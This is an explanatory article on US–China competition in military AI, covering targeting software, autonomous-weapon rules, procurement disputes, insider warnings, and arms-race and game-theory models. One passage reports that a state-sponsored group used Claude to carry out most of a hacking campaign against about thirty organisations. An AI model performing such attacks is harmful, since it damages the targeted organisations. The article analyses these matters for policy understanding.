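# The US–China Race in Military AI and the Reception of Insider Warnings

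## Military AI and the two rivals: background

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from scheduling aircraft repairs and sorting satellite images to choosing targets and guiding weapons. The United States and China are its leading developers, and each government defends its own pace by pointing to the other's. The Department of Defense, commonly called the Pentagon, is responsible for most of the American work. In September 2025 the government gave it a second name, the Department of War. Most of the Chinese work belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which answers to the Communist Party. Two terms from political science are common in discussions of the rivalry. A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to feel safer make its rival feel less safe and respond in kind. An arms race is an unusually fast military build-up by rivals,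 each driven by what the other does.

### Advice, weapons and cyber operations

Public debate about military AI often treats advisory software, AI-controlled weapons and hacking programs as one subject, although they fall under different rules and the evidence about them differs.

A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions, leaving the decision to a person. The best-documented American example is the Maven Smart System, the core of the Pentagon's AI targeting and intelligence programme, Maven. According to *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), the system combines satellite and drone imagery, radar, phone locations and social media, and the Army uses it to picture a battlefield and pick out possible targets. Much less is publicly known about Chinese equivalents. A paper that came to light in 2024 describes ChatBIT,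 an experimental chatbot that researchers with ties to the PLA's Academy of Military Science built from Meta's freely downloadable Llama model to process intelligence and help with operational decisions. There is no public evidence that any PLA unit uses it.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is the Phalanx, a Gatling gun that has protected US Navy ships at close range since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly, but can switch on an automatic mode when more missiles or aircraft are coming in than a person can track (Horowitz 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Chinese destroyers carry a radar-directed gun for the same job, the Type 730, but how far their crews let it fire by itself is not public.

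Both governments say less about weapons that would search a wide area for people or vehicles, which are closer than either gun to what campaigners mean by "killer robots". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), senior US officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons. They have said that it may be compelled to develop them if its competitors do.

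In cyber operations, AI finds software flaws, which people or programs then repair or exploit. The Pentagon has bought Mayhem, which won a 2016 contest run by its research agency, DARPA, for programs that find and patch flaws without human help. Mayhem is mainly defensive, and the United States keeps its offensive tools secret. The clearest public case involving China was reported in November 2025 by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic said that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of a campaign against about thirty organisations. This account rests largely on Anthropic's word, and no public evidence ties the group to the PLA in particular.

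The lines between these uses are less clear than the definitions suggest. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike is itself selecting and engaging those targets, whatever drone or missile carries the explosive. CSIS would count such software as an autonomous weapon once it can act without an operator, and expects that to happen soon. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, complains that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people regularly confuse narrower labels such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

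Many of the disputes are about human control, which means that a person with enough time and information to refuse decides whether to use force. A decision-support system does not guarantee human control. Commanders and operators are supposed to check AI-generated targets independently, but Toh and Ayoub warn that they may come to defer to the machine too readily. An officer who approves a long list of recommendations in a few minutes has only formally made the decisions.

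### How the United States organises the work

The Pentagon buys much of its AI from private companies. Project Maven began in 2017 as a pilot with companies including Google and Palantir, a data-analytics firm, to develop software that could pick out people and objects in drone footage and satellite images. Palantir now holds a large Army contract for data and AI tools, and Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon supply cloud computing. In July 2025 the Pentagon turned to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google for prototype agents based on their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini). The Defense Innovation Unit links the Pentagon with Silicon Valley.

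Buying AI systems from companies is fast because the companies have already paid for much of the research, but it also leaves the buyer dependent on them. Because many of the systems are proprietary, Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon itself has the data to check how well they work.

The US government worries that a supplier might switch off AI systems the military uses. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI wherever it is suitable and to buy from several vendors. Agencies must also ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially change a system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

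That memorandum followed a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon had adopted a policy of requiring "any lawful use" terms, which let the government use a model for any legal purpose without further limits from the company. Anthropic refused to give up its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon took coercive action against the company, including designating it a supply chain risk, a label that bars or discourages military contractors from using a company's products.

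### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon policy. It dates from 2012, and the latest public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve every shot, though news reports and even officials often describe it in one of those ways.

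Its central requirement is that the design of any weapon with autonomous functions must leave commanders and operators able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the setting. Developers must also test the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or request more input from an operator.

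Some autonomous weapons need two further approvals, one before formal development and one before fielding. Three senior officials must agree each time: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary responsible for research (before development) or acquisition (before fielding). They check, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, that its design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

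Several kinds of weapon are exempt from these approvals, including supervised systems, such as the Phalanx, that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, are also exempt. Under the directive, a missile sent against one particular formation of tanks is semi-autonomous, while one sent to find any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank does not count as a specific group. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the extra reviews in cases of urgent military need.

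Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, stresses that it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon and places no limits on research, prototypes or experiments. The words "human in the loop" do not appear in it, and he says the omission was deliberate. As an example of human judgment without a human in the loop, he describes a future air-to-air missile flying where radio links have failed. A commander authorises the use of force and a pilot launches the missile, which then looks for an aircraft with its own image-recognition software and cannot be called back. Horowitz considers the two human decisions before launch sufficient, much as they are for radar-guided missiles today, and holds that the commander remains accountable.

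He presents the requirements as mostly restating what any weapon must already satisfy. If he is right, the directive should slow developers very little, but it also offers little assurance that a person will judge each strike. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion is usually read as leaving out decision-support software such as the Maven Smart System.

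Outsiders cannot easily tell how the reviews work in practice. DefenseScoop (2023), a trade news outlet, asked the Pentagon for months whether any weapons had gone through the revised process, and the department would not say which had. Congress gets more information, because the law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, report to them each year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and tell them about waivers.

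NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year after that. By early December there was no public sign of a new text. The Pentagon may have finished an update without publishing it, but the 2023 version remains the only one publicly available.

### How China organises the work

Chinese military writers describe modern war as passing through stages. Mechanised forces fight with engines and armour. Informationised forces, in the PLA's term, add sensors, networks and precision weapons. In the next stage, "intelligentised" warfare, forces use AI throughout their operations to help commanders understand the battlefield and choose a plan, coordinate large numbers of uncrewed vehicles, and shorten the time from detection to attack. China's 2019 defence white paper described this kind of war as "on the horizon", and in 2022 Xi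 Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that the country would speed up work on unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

The idea particularly appeals to the PLA, which has not fought a major war since 1979. Its own newspapers have complained for years about officers who cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions, and software that advises commanders looks like a partial remedy. But intelligentised warfare is still a doctrine about where war is going, which makes it poor evidence of what PLA units can do now.

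China relies on military-civil fusion to get the technology. This policy joins civilian and military research, industry and talent so that each side benefits from the other's advances. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015, and a central commission that he chairs has overseen it since 2017. The policy draws in universities and private technology firms as well as the state-owned arms conglomerates and the PLA's own academies. Chinese companies have less room to refuse than American ones. A 2017 law obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work, and no Chinese company has fought the military in public as Anthropic fought the Pentagon. But fusion may be less complete than American officials suggest when they speak as though every Chinese AI company were an arm of the military. The leadership promotes it partly because the two sectors were so separate, and its need to keep pushing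 suggests that the policy may not be working smoothly.

Evidence on China's military AI is thin, and researchers have to gather it indirectly. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University examined 343 AI-related PLA equipment contracts from 2020 and found that many of the suppliers were young private companies. Notices the PLA was willing to post show what it wanted to buy, but they don't cover secret purchases or show whether the products worked. Military parades have a similar limit, since observers cannot tell from the outside of a drone whether its software can choose a target. China publishes no breakdown of its military AI spending and no counterpart to Directive 3000.09, and its legislature does not question generals in public.

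The American public record is fuller than China's, though far from open, as the Pentagon's silence about its weapons reviews suggests. This gap makes officials' comparisons of the two countries hard to check. NSPM-11 asserts that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but it names no country and offers no evidence. The charge may be true of China, but nobody can confirm it from public sources.

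### How the competition took shape

The rivalry took its present form in 2017. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April, and in July China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, whose listed uses included military command, simulation and equipment. After employees protested, Google said in 2018 that it would not renew its Maven contract. In October 2022 Washington restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, citing military uses. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to produce thousands of cheap, expendable drones. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) described the programme as likely to bring forward decisions about lethal autonomy. The PLA reorganised its information and cyber forces in 2024. Since then the leading American AI companies have taken on military work, and the Pentagon has started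 to build an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### Insider warnings

An insider warning is a public warning from someone who works or has worked on AI at a company or in a military programme, such as an engineer, executive, officer or civil servant. The term excludes warnings from campaigners and politicians, however well informed, and from academics who have never done such work.

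Insiders have warned about different things. The Google employees who protested in 2018 objected to any use of their company's technology in warfare. Nicolas Chaillan, the US Air Force's first chief software officer, resigned in 2021 and then told the *Financial Times* that the United States was losing the AI contest to China because it moved too slowly. Toh and Ayoub quote Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, as saying that the West has "empirically lost deterrence" against China, which he blames on red tape and too many rules. Horowitz complains more mildly that mistaken beliefs about Directive 3000.09 are holding back weapons the rules would allow.

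Inside knowledge does not settle which of them is right, and the people who have it often have an interest in the outcome. Sankar's company sells the Pentagon the software he says it should adopt faster, and Horowitz is defending a policy his own office wrote. An engineer who resigns in protest usually has less money at stake, but may have seen only a small part of a programme.

Nearly all the known warnings come from Americans or from people at Western companies. PLA-linked authors publish doubts about the reliability of military AI in Chinese journals, but they usually present these as problems for the PLA to solve as it moves toward intelligentised warfare. A Chinese engineer who publicly opposed working for the PLA would run far greater risks than Google's staff did, so the lack of such protests is weak evidence of what Chinese engineers think.

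## How rivalry can produce a race nobody wants

Whether the Pentagon should build military AI faster, as Sankar urges, or hold back depends partly on how China would respond. Scholars have studied such responses for about a century, mostly with battleships and missiles in mind. Their models explain how two governments can end up in an arms race that neither wanted, and what would have to change for them to avoid it.

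### The security dilemma

No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, so each has to provide its own defence. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains how this leads to a security dilemma even when nobody is planning an attack. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Such a navy could also seize German trade and colonies, whatever the British intended. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, British ministers believed it was meant for use against Britain. Jervis thinks they were right about the German fleet but failed to see that their own navy threatened Germany.

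A government that knows its weapons are for defence tends to assume that its rivals know this too, and so takes their objections as proof of hostile plans. At a Senate hearing in 1949 on the treaty that created NATO, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a nation planning aggression had any reason to fear it. But Jervis also describes the opposite mistake. In the 1930s, British leaders had the origins of the First World War in mind and treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom concessions would satisfy. The security dilemma explains how states that are content with what they have can frighten each other into arming, but it gives no way of knowing whether a particular rival is content.

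According to Jervis, two conditions decide how severe the dilemma is. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to hold one's own. If defence is easier, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival's next reply is smaller still, and the exchange dies down. If attack is easier, replies grow, and in a crisis both sides have reason to strike first. The other condition is whether observers can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. A state that builds forts frightens nobody much, and a neighbour that starts buying mobile heavy artillery gives warning of what it may be planning. Combining the two conditions produces four situations:

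| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons for attack and defence look alike | Doubly dangerous: arms races and pre-emptive wars are likely | A security dilemma exists, but states can often arm without endangering each other |
| Observers can tell them apart | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; purchases give warning | Doubly stable |

Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous case, largely because of a mistake. Trenches and machine guns had given defence an overwhelming advantage, but most leaders believed that the next war would be short and that whoever moved first would win. If the generals had known that defence was stronger, Jervis writes, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. What governments believe about a weapon can therefore matter as much as what it does, which is a problem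 when the technology is as new as military AI.

### Applying the two conditions to AI

The evidence on whether AI helps attackers or defenders is mixed. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026), an opinion essay on the war in Ukraine, describes a front line that has become a drone-dominated zone 20 miles wide, where people often survive for only minutes and a much larger Russian army can no longer advance. That looks like an advantage for defence, but Ukraine also uses long-range drones to hit oil facilities and military sites up to 1,000 miles away, which favours attack. Ferguson attributes much of Ukraine's success to Russian incompetence, and a war between the United States and China would probably take place mainly at sea and in the air, so the evidence from Ukraine may not apply to it.

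A small technical change could matter a great deal for nuclear weapons. Neither side can shield its cities from a nuclear attack, but each can retaliate, which Jervis treats as equivalent to an advantage for defence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report fears that very advanced AI could locate an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving the adversary unable to retaliate. Political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such a search even if the AI were far more intelligent than people. Rendall and colleagues reply that unjustified worries about a first strike could still make governments quick to attack, much as a false belief did in 1914.

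Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to distinguish. Jervis's clearest tests for telling them apart rely on physical limits. A fort cannot move, and a short-range aircraft cannot reach far into enemy territory, but software has no range. A program that recognises vehicles in drone footage is as useful to an army landing on a coast as to the army defending it, and a program that finds flaws in computer code helps people exploit them as well as repair them. Even a short-range gun such as the Phalanx is ambiguous, because it can protect a ship on its way to attack. Jervis makes the same point about Egypt's air defences, without which Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973.

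Weapons purchases also give less warning than they used to. Jervis assumed that a state almost always needs a fair amount of time to acquire attack weapons and cannot easily hide them. But a software update can change a drone's capabilities overnight without changing its appearance. Rendall and colleagues note that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of what it can do are often wrong, so two governments may each conclude that they are ahead. Ferguson calls reliable verification nearly impossible, since a country can conceal or falsify its software and training data. That seems too sweeping, because inspectors can visit data centres and drone factories and count chips. From the chips, however, they would learn how much computing a country could do, but little about whether its software plans supply convoys or air strikes.

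AI therefore belongs in the upper row of the table. Its column is unsettled and probably varies by use.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Game theory makes the role of trust more precise. Suppose two governments each decide whether to restrain their military AI or race, without seeing the other's choice. Each receives a payoff of R if both restrain, P if both race, T if it races alone and S if it restrains alone.

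In a prisoner's dilemma, each government does best if it races while the other holds back. Its second-best outcome is that both hold back, its third is that both race, and its worst is that it holds back while the other races. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the other side does, so both governments race, although both would have preferred that neither did.

In a stag hunt, R is the highest payoff, followed by T, P and S. The name comes from a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Every hunter prefers venison to rabbit, so he leaves only if he suspects that someone else will.

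How much confidence does restraint require? Let p be the chance that the other side restrains. The expected payoffs are:

- restrain: pR + (1 − p)S
- race: pT + (1 − p)P

Restraint pays when p(R − T) is greater than (1 − p)(P − S). Solving for p gives:

p > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, each side races if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is below 2/3. An American president who thought there was a 60 per cent chance that China would hold back would therefore race, despite preferring that both hold back. If Chinese leaders had the same doubts about Washington, they would race too, and each side would see its suspicions confirmed. This can happen even if neither side is greedy or mistaken about its interests.

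Verification through inspections can give each side grounds for a higher p. It also gives early warning of cheating, which makes restraining alone less damaging and so raises S. If early warning lifts S from 0 to 1, the threshold falls from two thirds to one half, and if it lifts S to 1.5, the threshold falls to one third. Jervis argues similarly, without the numbers, that a state that can survive being cheated can safely wait and see what its rival does. He also suggests breaking a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that no single betrayal does much damage.

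Trust doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. R − T is negative, so the inequality never holds, even if each government is certain that the other will show restraint. Repetition can change this. Suppose that R = 3, T = 4 and P = 2, that the governments face the same choice every year, and that each will race permanently once it catches the other cheating. A government that cheats gets T for one year and P every year after that. If w is the weight a government gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's, restraint is at least as good as cheating when w is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which here is one half. If the cheating goes unnoticed for two years, w has to be at least 0.71. Slow detection therefore makes restraint harder to sustain, and detection would probably be slow with software.

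Researchers disagree about which game-theoretic model describes the AI race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country's payoff is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Any country that slows down for safety loses ground, so all of them cut safety to the minimum. This result depends on the payoff formula, which leaves out the harm an unsafe system could do to the country that owns it.

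*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If leaders consider a catastrophe only moderately bad compared with losing, both states race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. If leaders consider it much worse than losing, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to pause only if it expects the other to do the same. At the extreme, both pause without needing to trust each other. In some cases the state that is ahead pauses and the one behind races to catch up. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a pause, but opponents of a pause could also use the model, because its result depends on how leaders judge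 the danger.

Most military AI probably fits the prisoner's dilemma better than the stag hunt. Mistakes by a targeting program kill people, but they seldom threaten the survival of the state that fielded it. AI that could set off a nuclear war does threaten that state's survival, so the case for a stag hunt is much stronger there. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing how language models choose in such games, presents limiting autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma and adopting safe practices as a stag hunt. The payoffs are assumptions built into the test, so they are not evidence of what any government wants.

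A third possibility is that both sides prefer racing together to restraining together, which game theorists call Deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used payoffs of this kind for each round: 2.4 for being unsafe alone, 2 if both players are unsafe, 1 if both are safe and 0.6 for being safe alone. Over a whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each, before accounting for the risk of losing everything at the end. If that risk exceeds about 13 per cent, mutual safety is worth more, even though the unsafe choice still scores higher in every round. Governments that judge each new weapon separately could likewise miss a danger that builds up over many weapons.

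### How long an agreement could last

Even where both sides gain from restraint, they have to pay for monitoring. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI between a leading country and another six months behind. The agreement can hold as long as monitoring close enough to deter secret development costs neither country more than the pause is worth to it. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a country that cheated could move faster each month. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch the leader, but one that cheated two years later would need less than six. The leader would then have less time to react, so closer monitoring would be necessary.

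In Gan's example, cooperation stops being sustainable after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. These figures come from an invented scenario and are not forecasts. More importantly, a race between the two remains possible even when monitoring costs little, so verification makes restraint feasible but does not guarantee it. Gan also leaves out a risk that other scholars consider decisive in arms control, which is that whatever a country shows inspectors to prove its compliance may help an enemy attack it. That risk could be high for military AI, because checking a targeting system properly might mean revealing how to fool it.

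### Richardson's equations

Games of this sort describe a single choice or a series of separate ones. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, wanted to describe how arms build up over time. He began writing equations for the causes of war while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War, according to Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*. For two countries with arms levels x and y, they are:

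- dx/dt = ky − ax + g
- dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the speeds at which the two countries add arms. Each country adds more when its rival has more (k and l measure how strongly it reacts) and less when its own forces are already a burden (a and b measure this effect, which Richardson called fatigue). Grievances, g and h, push arms up even if the rival has none. Arms stop changing when both speeds are zero, at x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl).

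The countries settle at that level only if ab > kl. To see why, suppose one country adds a single unit of arms. Its rival eventually responds with l/b units, and the first country answers each of those with k/a units, so it adds kl/(ab) units in response to its own original one. If that number is below one, each round is smaller than the last and the build-up fades, but if it is above one, the rounds keep growing and the build-up never stops.

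Arms can rise steeply well before that point. Take two identical countries with a = b = 1 and g = h = 1. When k and l are both 0.5, each country settles at 2 units of arms. At 0.8 each settles at 5, and at 0.9 at 10. An 80 per cent increase in reactions, from 0.5 to 0.9, therefore raises arms fivefold with no change in grievances. At 1 there is no stable level, and above 1 the growth accelerates. Cheaper weapons have a similar effect. If k and l stay at 0.5 but a and b fall from 1 to 0.6, arms also rise from 2 to 10. Mass-produced drones guided by inexpensive software might lower a and b.

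In the equations, two satisfied countries, with negative values for g and h, can also race if they react strongly to each other and both start out heavily armed. Richardson suspected that people often mistake defensiveness for aggression.

Richardson tested the model on the years before 1914. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, reproduces his figures, which show the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rising from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The yearly increases grew almost exactly in step with the total. Richardson called the fit "marvelously good", but it rests on four data points. As Smith points out, budgets would grow in the same pattern if each country were arming for domestic reasons, or if both were reacting to a third country. Later studies have found little evidence that such equations are stable.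 Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship broke down at about the time both acquired nuclear weapons.

The runaway result also depends on each country reacting to its rival's total arms. If each reacts instead to the gap between its rival's arms and its own, the equations always settle at a stable level. For military AI, researchers have not agreed on what quantity to use for x and y. Smith warns that this kind of freedom in choosing what to measure lets people try measures until one confirms what they already believed.

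### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Unlike Richardson's equations and the basic games, this model allows a competitor to get ahead by being careless. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

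A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can win by cutting safety when μ is small.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, one of n teams that lowers its safety s by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting another team win, where e is the enmity between teams, so it gains se/μ for each unit of safety given up. It loses 1/n per unit, because it would have won anyway with that probability and now runs a greater risk of disaster when it does. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, so safety falls with more teams or more enmity. With more teams,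 each is less likely to be the winner whose carelessness causes the disaster, so each has less to lose by taking risks.

The table below applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a few cases and shows the probability of disaster in each.

| Weight of skill (μ) | Teams | Enmity (e) | No capabilities known | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
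| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Information raises the risk because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worth taking. A team that knows only its own capability gambles if it is weak. When all capabilities are known, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 40 per cent. A close race is therefore the most dangerous kind, as Roussel and colleagues also found.

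There are exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know each other's skill are safer than teams that know only their own, as the first row shows. Extra teams can slightly reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win.

The danger of information in the race model does not rule out inspections. Teams in the model learn how strong their rivals are and have no agreement to protect, while an inspector checks whether a rival is keeping a promise. In practice, the same visit may reveal both a rival's strength and whether it is complying. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this tension, noting that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

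In military AI, safety would mean things like testing a weapon under realistic conditions before fielding it. The model fits only loosely, because armed forces field many systems over many years and no single winner ends the contest. The model also assumes that a disaster is as bad for the reckless team as for everyone else, which gives that team some reason for caution. A government that rushes an unreliable weapon into service has less reason to be careful when the weapon mostly kills foreign civilians, because it suffers less of the harm.

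### What the models leave out

All these models start from assumptions about what governments want, so they cannot show whether American and Chinese leaders would prefer mutual restraint. That is part of the question of whether the present competition is an arms race. Preferences also change. Jervis notes that leaders cannot bind their successors, so even a government that trusts its rival today has to consider who may be in power there in ten years.

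Treating each country as a single decision-maker also hides its domestic politics. Smith cites the peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, who thought that weapons programmes owed more to institutions at home than to the enemy's actions. Suppose that, in the stag hunt, building weapons brings leaders an extra benefit of m at home, in jobs, votes or the support of the armed forces, whatever the rival does. With the payoffs used earlier, the threshold for restraint becomes (2 + m)/3. At m = 0.5, leaders need to be 83 per cent confident that the other side will hold back. At m = 1, no degree of confidence makes restraint the better choice. An agreement with a foreign rival would then fail for domestic reasons that inspections could not address.

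These models also leave out companies or treat them as states. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* could be companies or states, but a real AI company can sell to its government, lobby it or refuse its requests, and may care more about beating another American company than about beating China. Gan's model assumes that a government can decide to pause its whole industry, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that a government and its suppliers can want quite different things.

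Adding more countries can make a stable level of arms unstable. Suppose that in Richardson's equations each country has a = 1 and reacts to each rival with a strength of 0.6. Any two of them would settle at a stable level, because 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is less than 1. With three countries, each reacts to two rivals with a combined strength of 1.2, which is more than a, so arms grow without limit. The United States and China both watch other countries, including Russia and India, so an agreement between the two might not be enough to hold their arms steady.

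Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that smaller wars between other countries probably speed up military AI competition between great powers, by showing what new weapons can do and spreading the knowledge of how to use them. They are less sure that this makes a great-power war more likely, which depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence. A two-country model leaves out these smaller wars, although they could lead both governments to arm faster even when neither had provoked the other.

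## What each side is building, and whether it is an arms race

The models in the previous section assume that each government arms because the other does. There is direct evidence that the United States and China react to each other this way, but both are also building much that they would probably build anyway.

### The 2025 parade and the American response

At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, Chinese forces displayed several models of drone designed to fly autonomously into battle beside fighter jets. The New York Times' *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race*, published in April 2026, cites three US defence and intelligence officials who said that the Pentagon then judged its own programme for unmanned combat aircraft to be behind China's. US officials pressed companies to speed up. In March 2026, three months ahead of schedule, the Californian defence start-up Anduril began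 producing a similar-looking drone, the Fury, at a factory outside Columbus, Ohio. One defence official described the early start as part of an effort to close the gap with China.

The parade probably changed less than this sequence suggests. The US Air Force had chosen Anduril in April 2024 to build prototypes of the Fury, and the company had announced the Ohio factory in January 2025. The programme was therefore already under way, though China's display may have brought production forward by three months. The officials also had a reason to stress the gap, since the Pentagon was about to ask Congress for its largest budget ever, and they could learn little about the drones' software from a parade.

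China has followed American programmes too. The American company Kratos first flew a drone of this type, the Valkyrie, in 2019, and a very similar Chinese aircraft appeared at the Zhuhai air show in 2021. The New York Times reports that the PLA has also tried to replicate the American Joint Fires Network, which is meant to let a sensor in one part of the world direct a strike from another. Intelligence officials told the newspaper that operatives from China, the United States and Russia study one another's factories, military displays and weapons deals.

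### The Pentagon's AI strategy and budget

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that puts speed first. It aims to make the armed forces "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", as quoted by the Kroc Institute, a peace research centre at the University of Notre Dame. Lawfare, a national security law publication, quotes Hegseth as reasoning that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means that an AI system does what the people in charge of it intend.

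According to Inkstick, a magazine critical of it, the strategy requires the Pentagon to favour suppliers that can update their systems fastest, get the latest technology into military systems within weeks, and sharply cut internal controls on data. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* likewise give up safety to get ahead.

Spending is harder to follow because sources cite several overlapping totals. For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon requested more than $13 billion for autonomous systems, according to the New York Times. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems and a further $58.5 billion for AI and the networks that link commanders, sensors and weapons.

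Of the $58.5 billion, $46.0 billion is for government-owned computing: large data centres, regional centres near military commands, and computers in containers that units can take into the field. The Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network share $2.3 billion, and AI research gets $2.2 billion.

Most of the autonomy money, $39.2 billion, is for Drone Dominance, a programme to buy drones in very large numbers. This consists of $16.9 billion for the drones themselves, $13.5 billion for supplying them in wartime, $4.3 billion for staff and training, and $4.5 billion for the software and connections that let them operate together. The programme's full request is $53.6 billion, which also includes $14.4 billion for defences against enemy drones at more than 250 sites. The software and connections are the closest item to AI, at about 8 per cent of the full request. In April, officials also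 gave reporters a total of about $70 billion for drones and defences against them, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

Congress may never provide most of this. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) places the data centres and all of Drone Dominance in a $350 billion package outside the ordinary defence budget. Congress would have to pass the package through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. In mid-November, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) described the full request as a long shot. A week later Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the package was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

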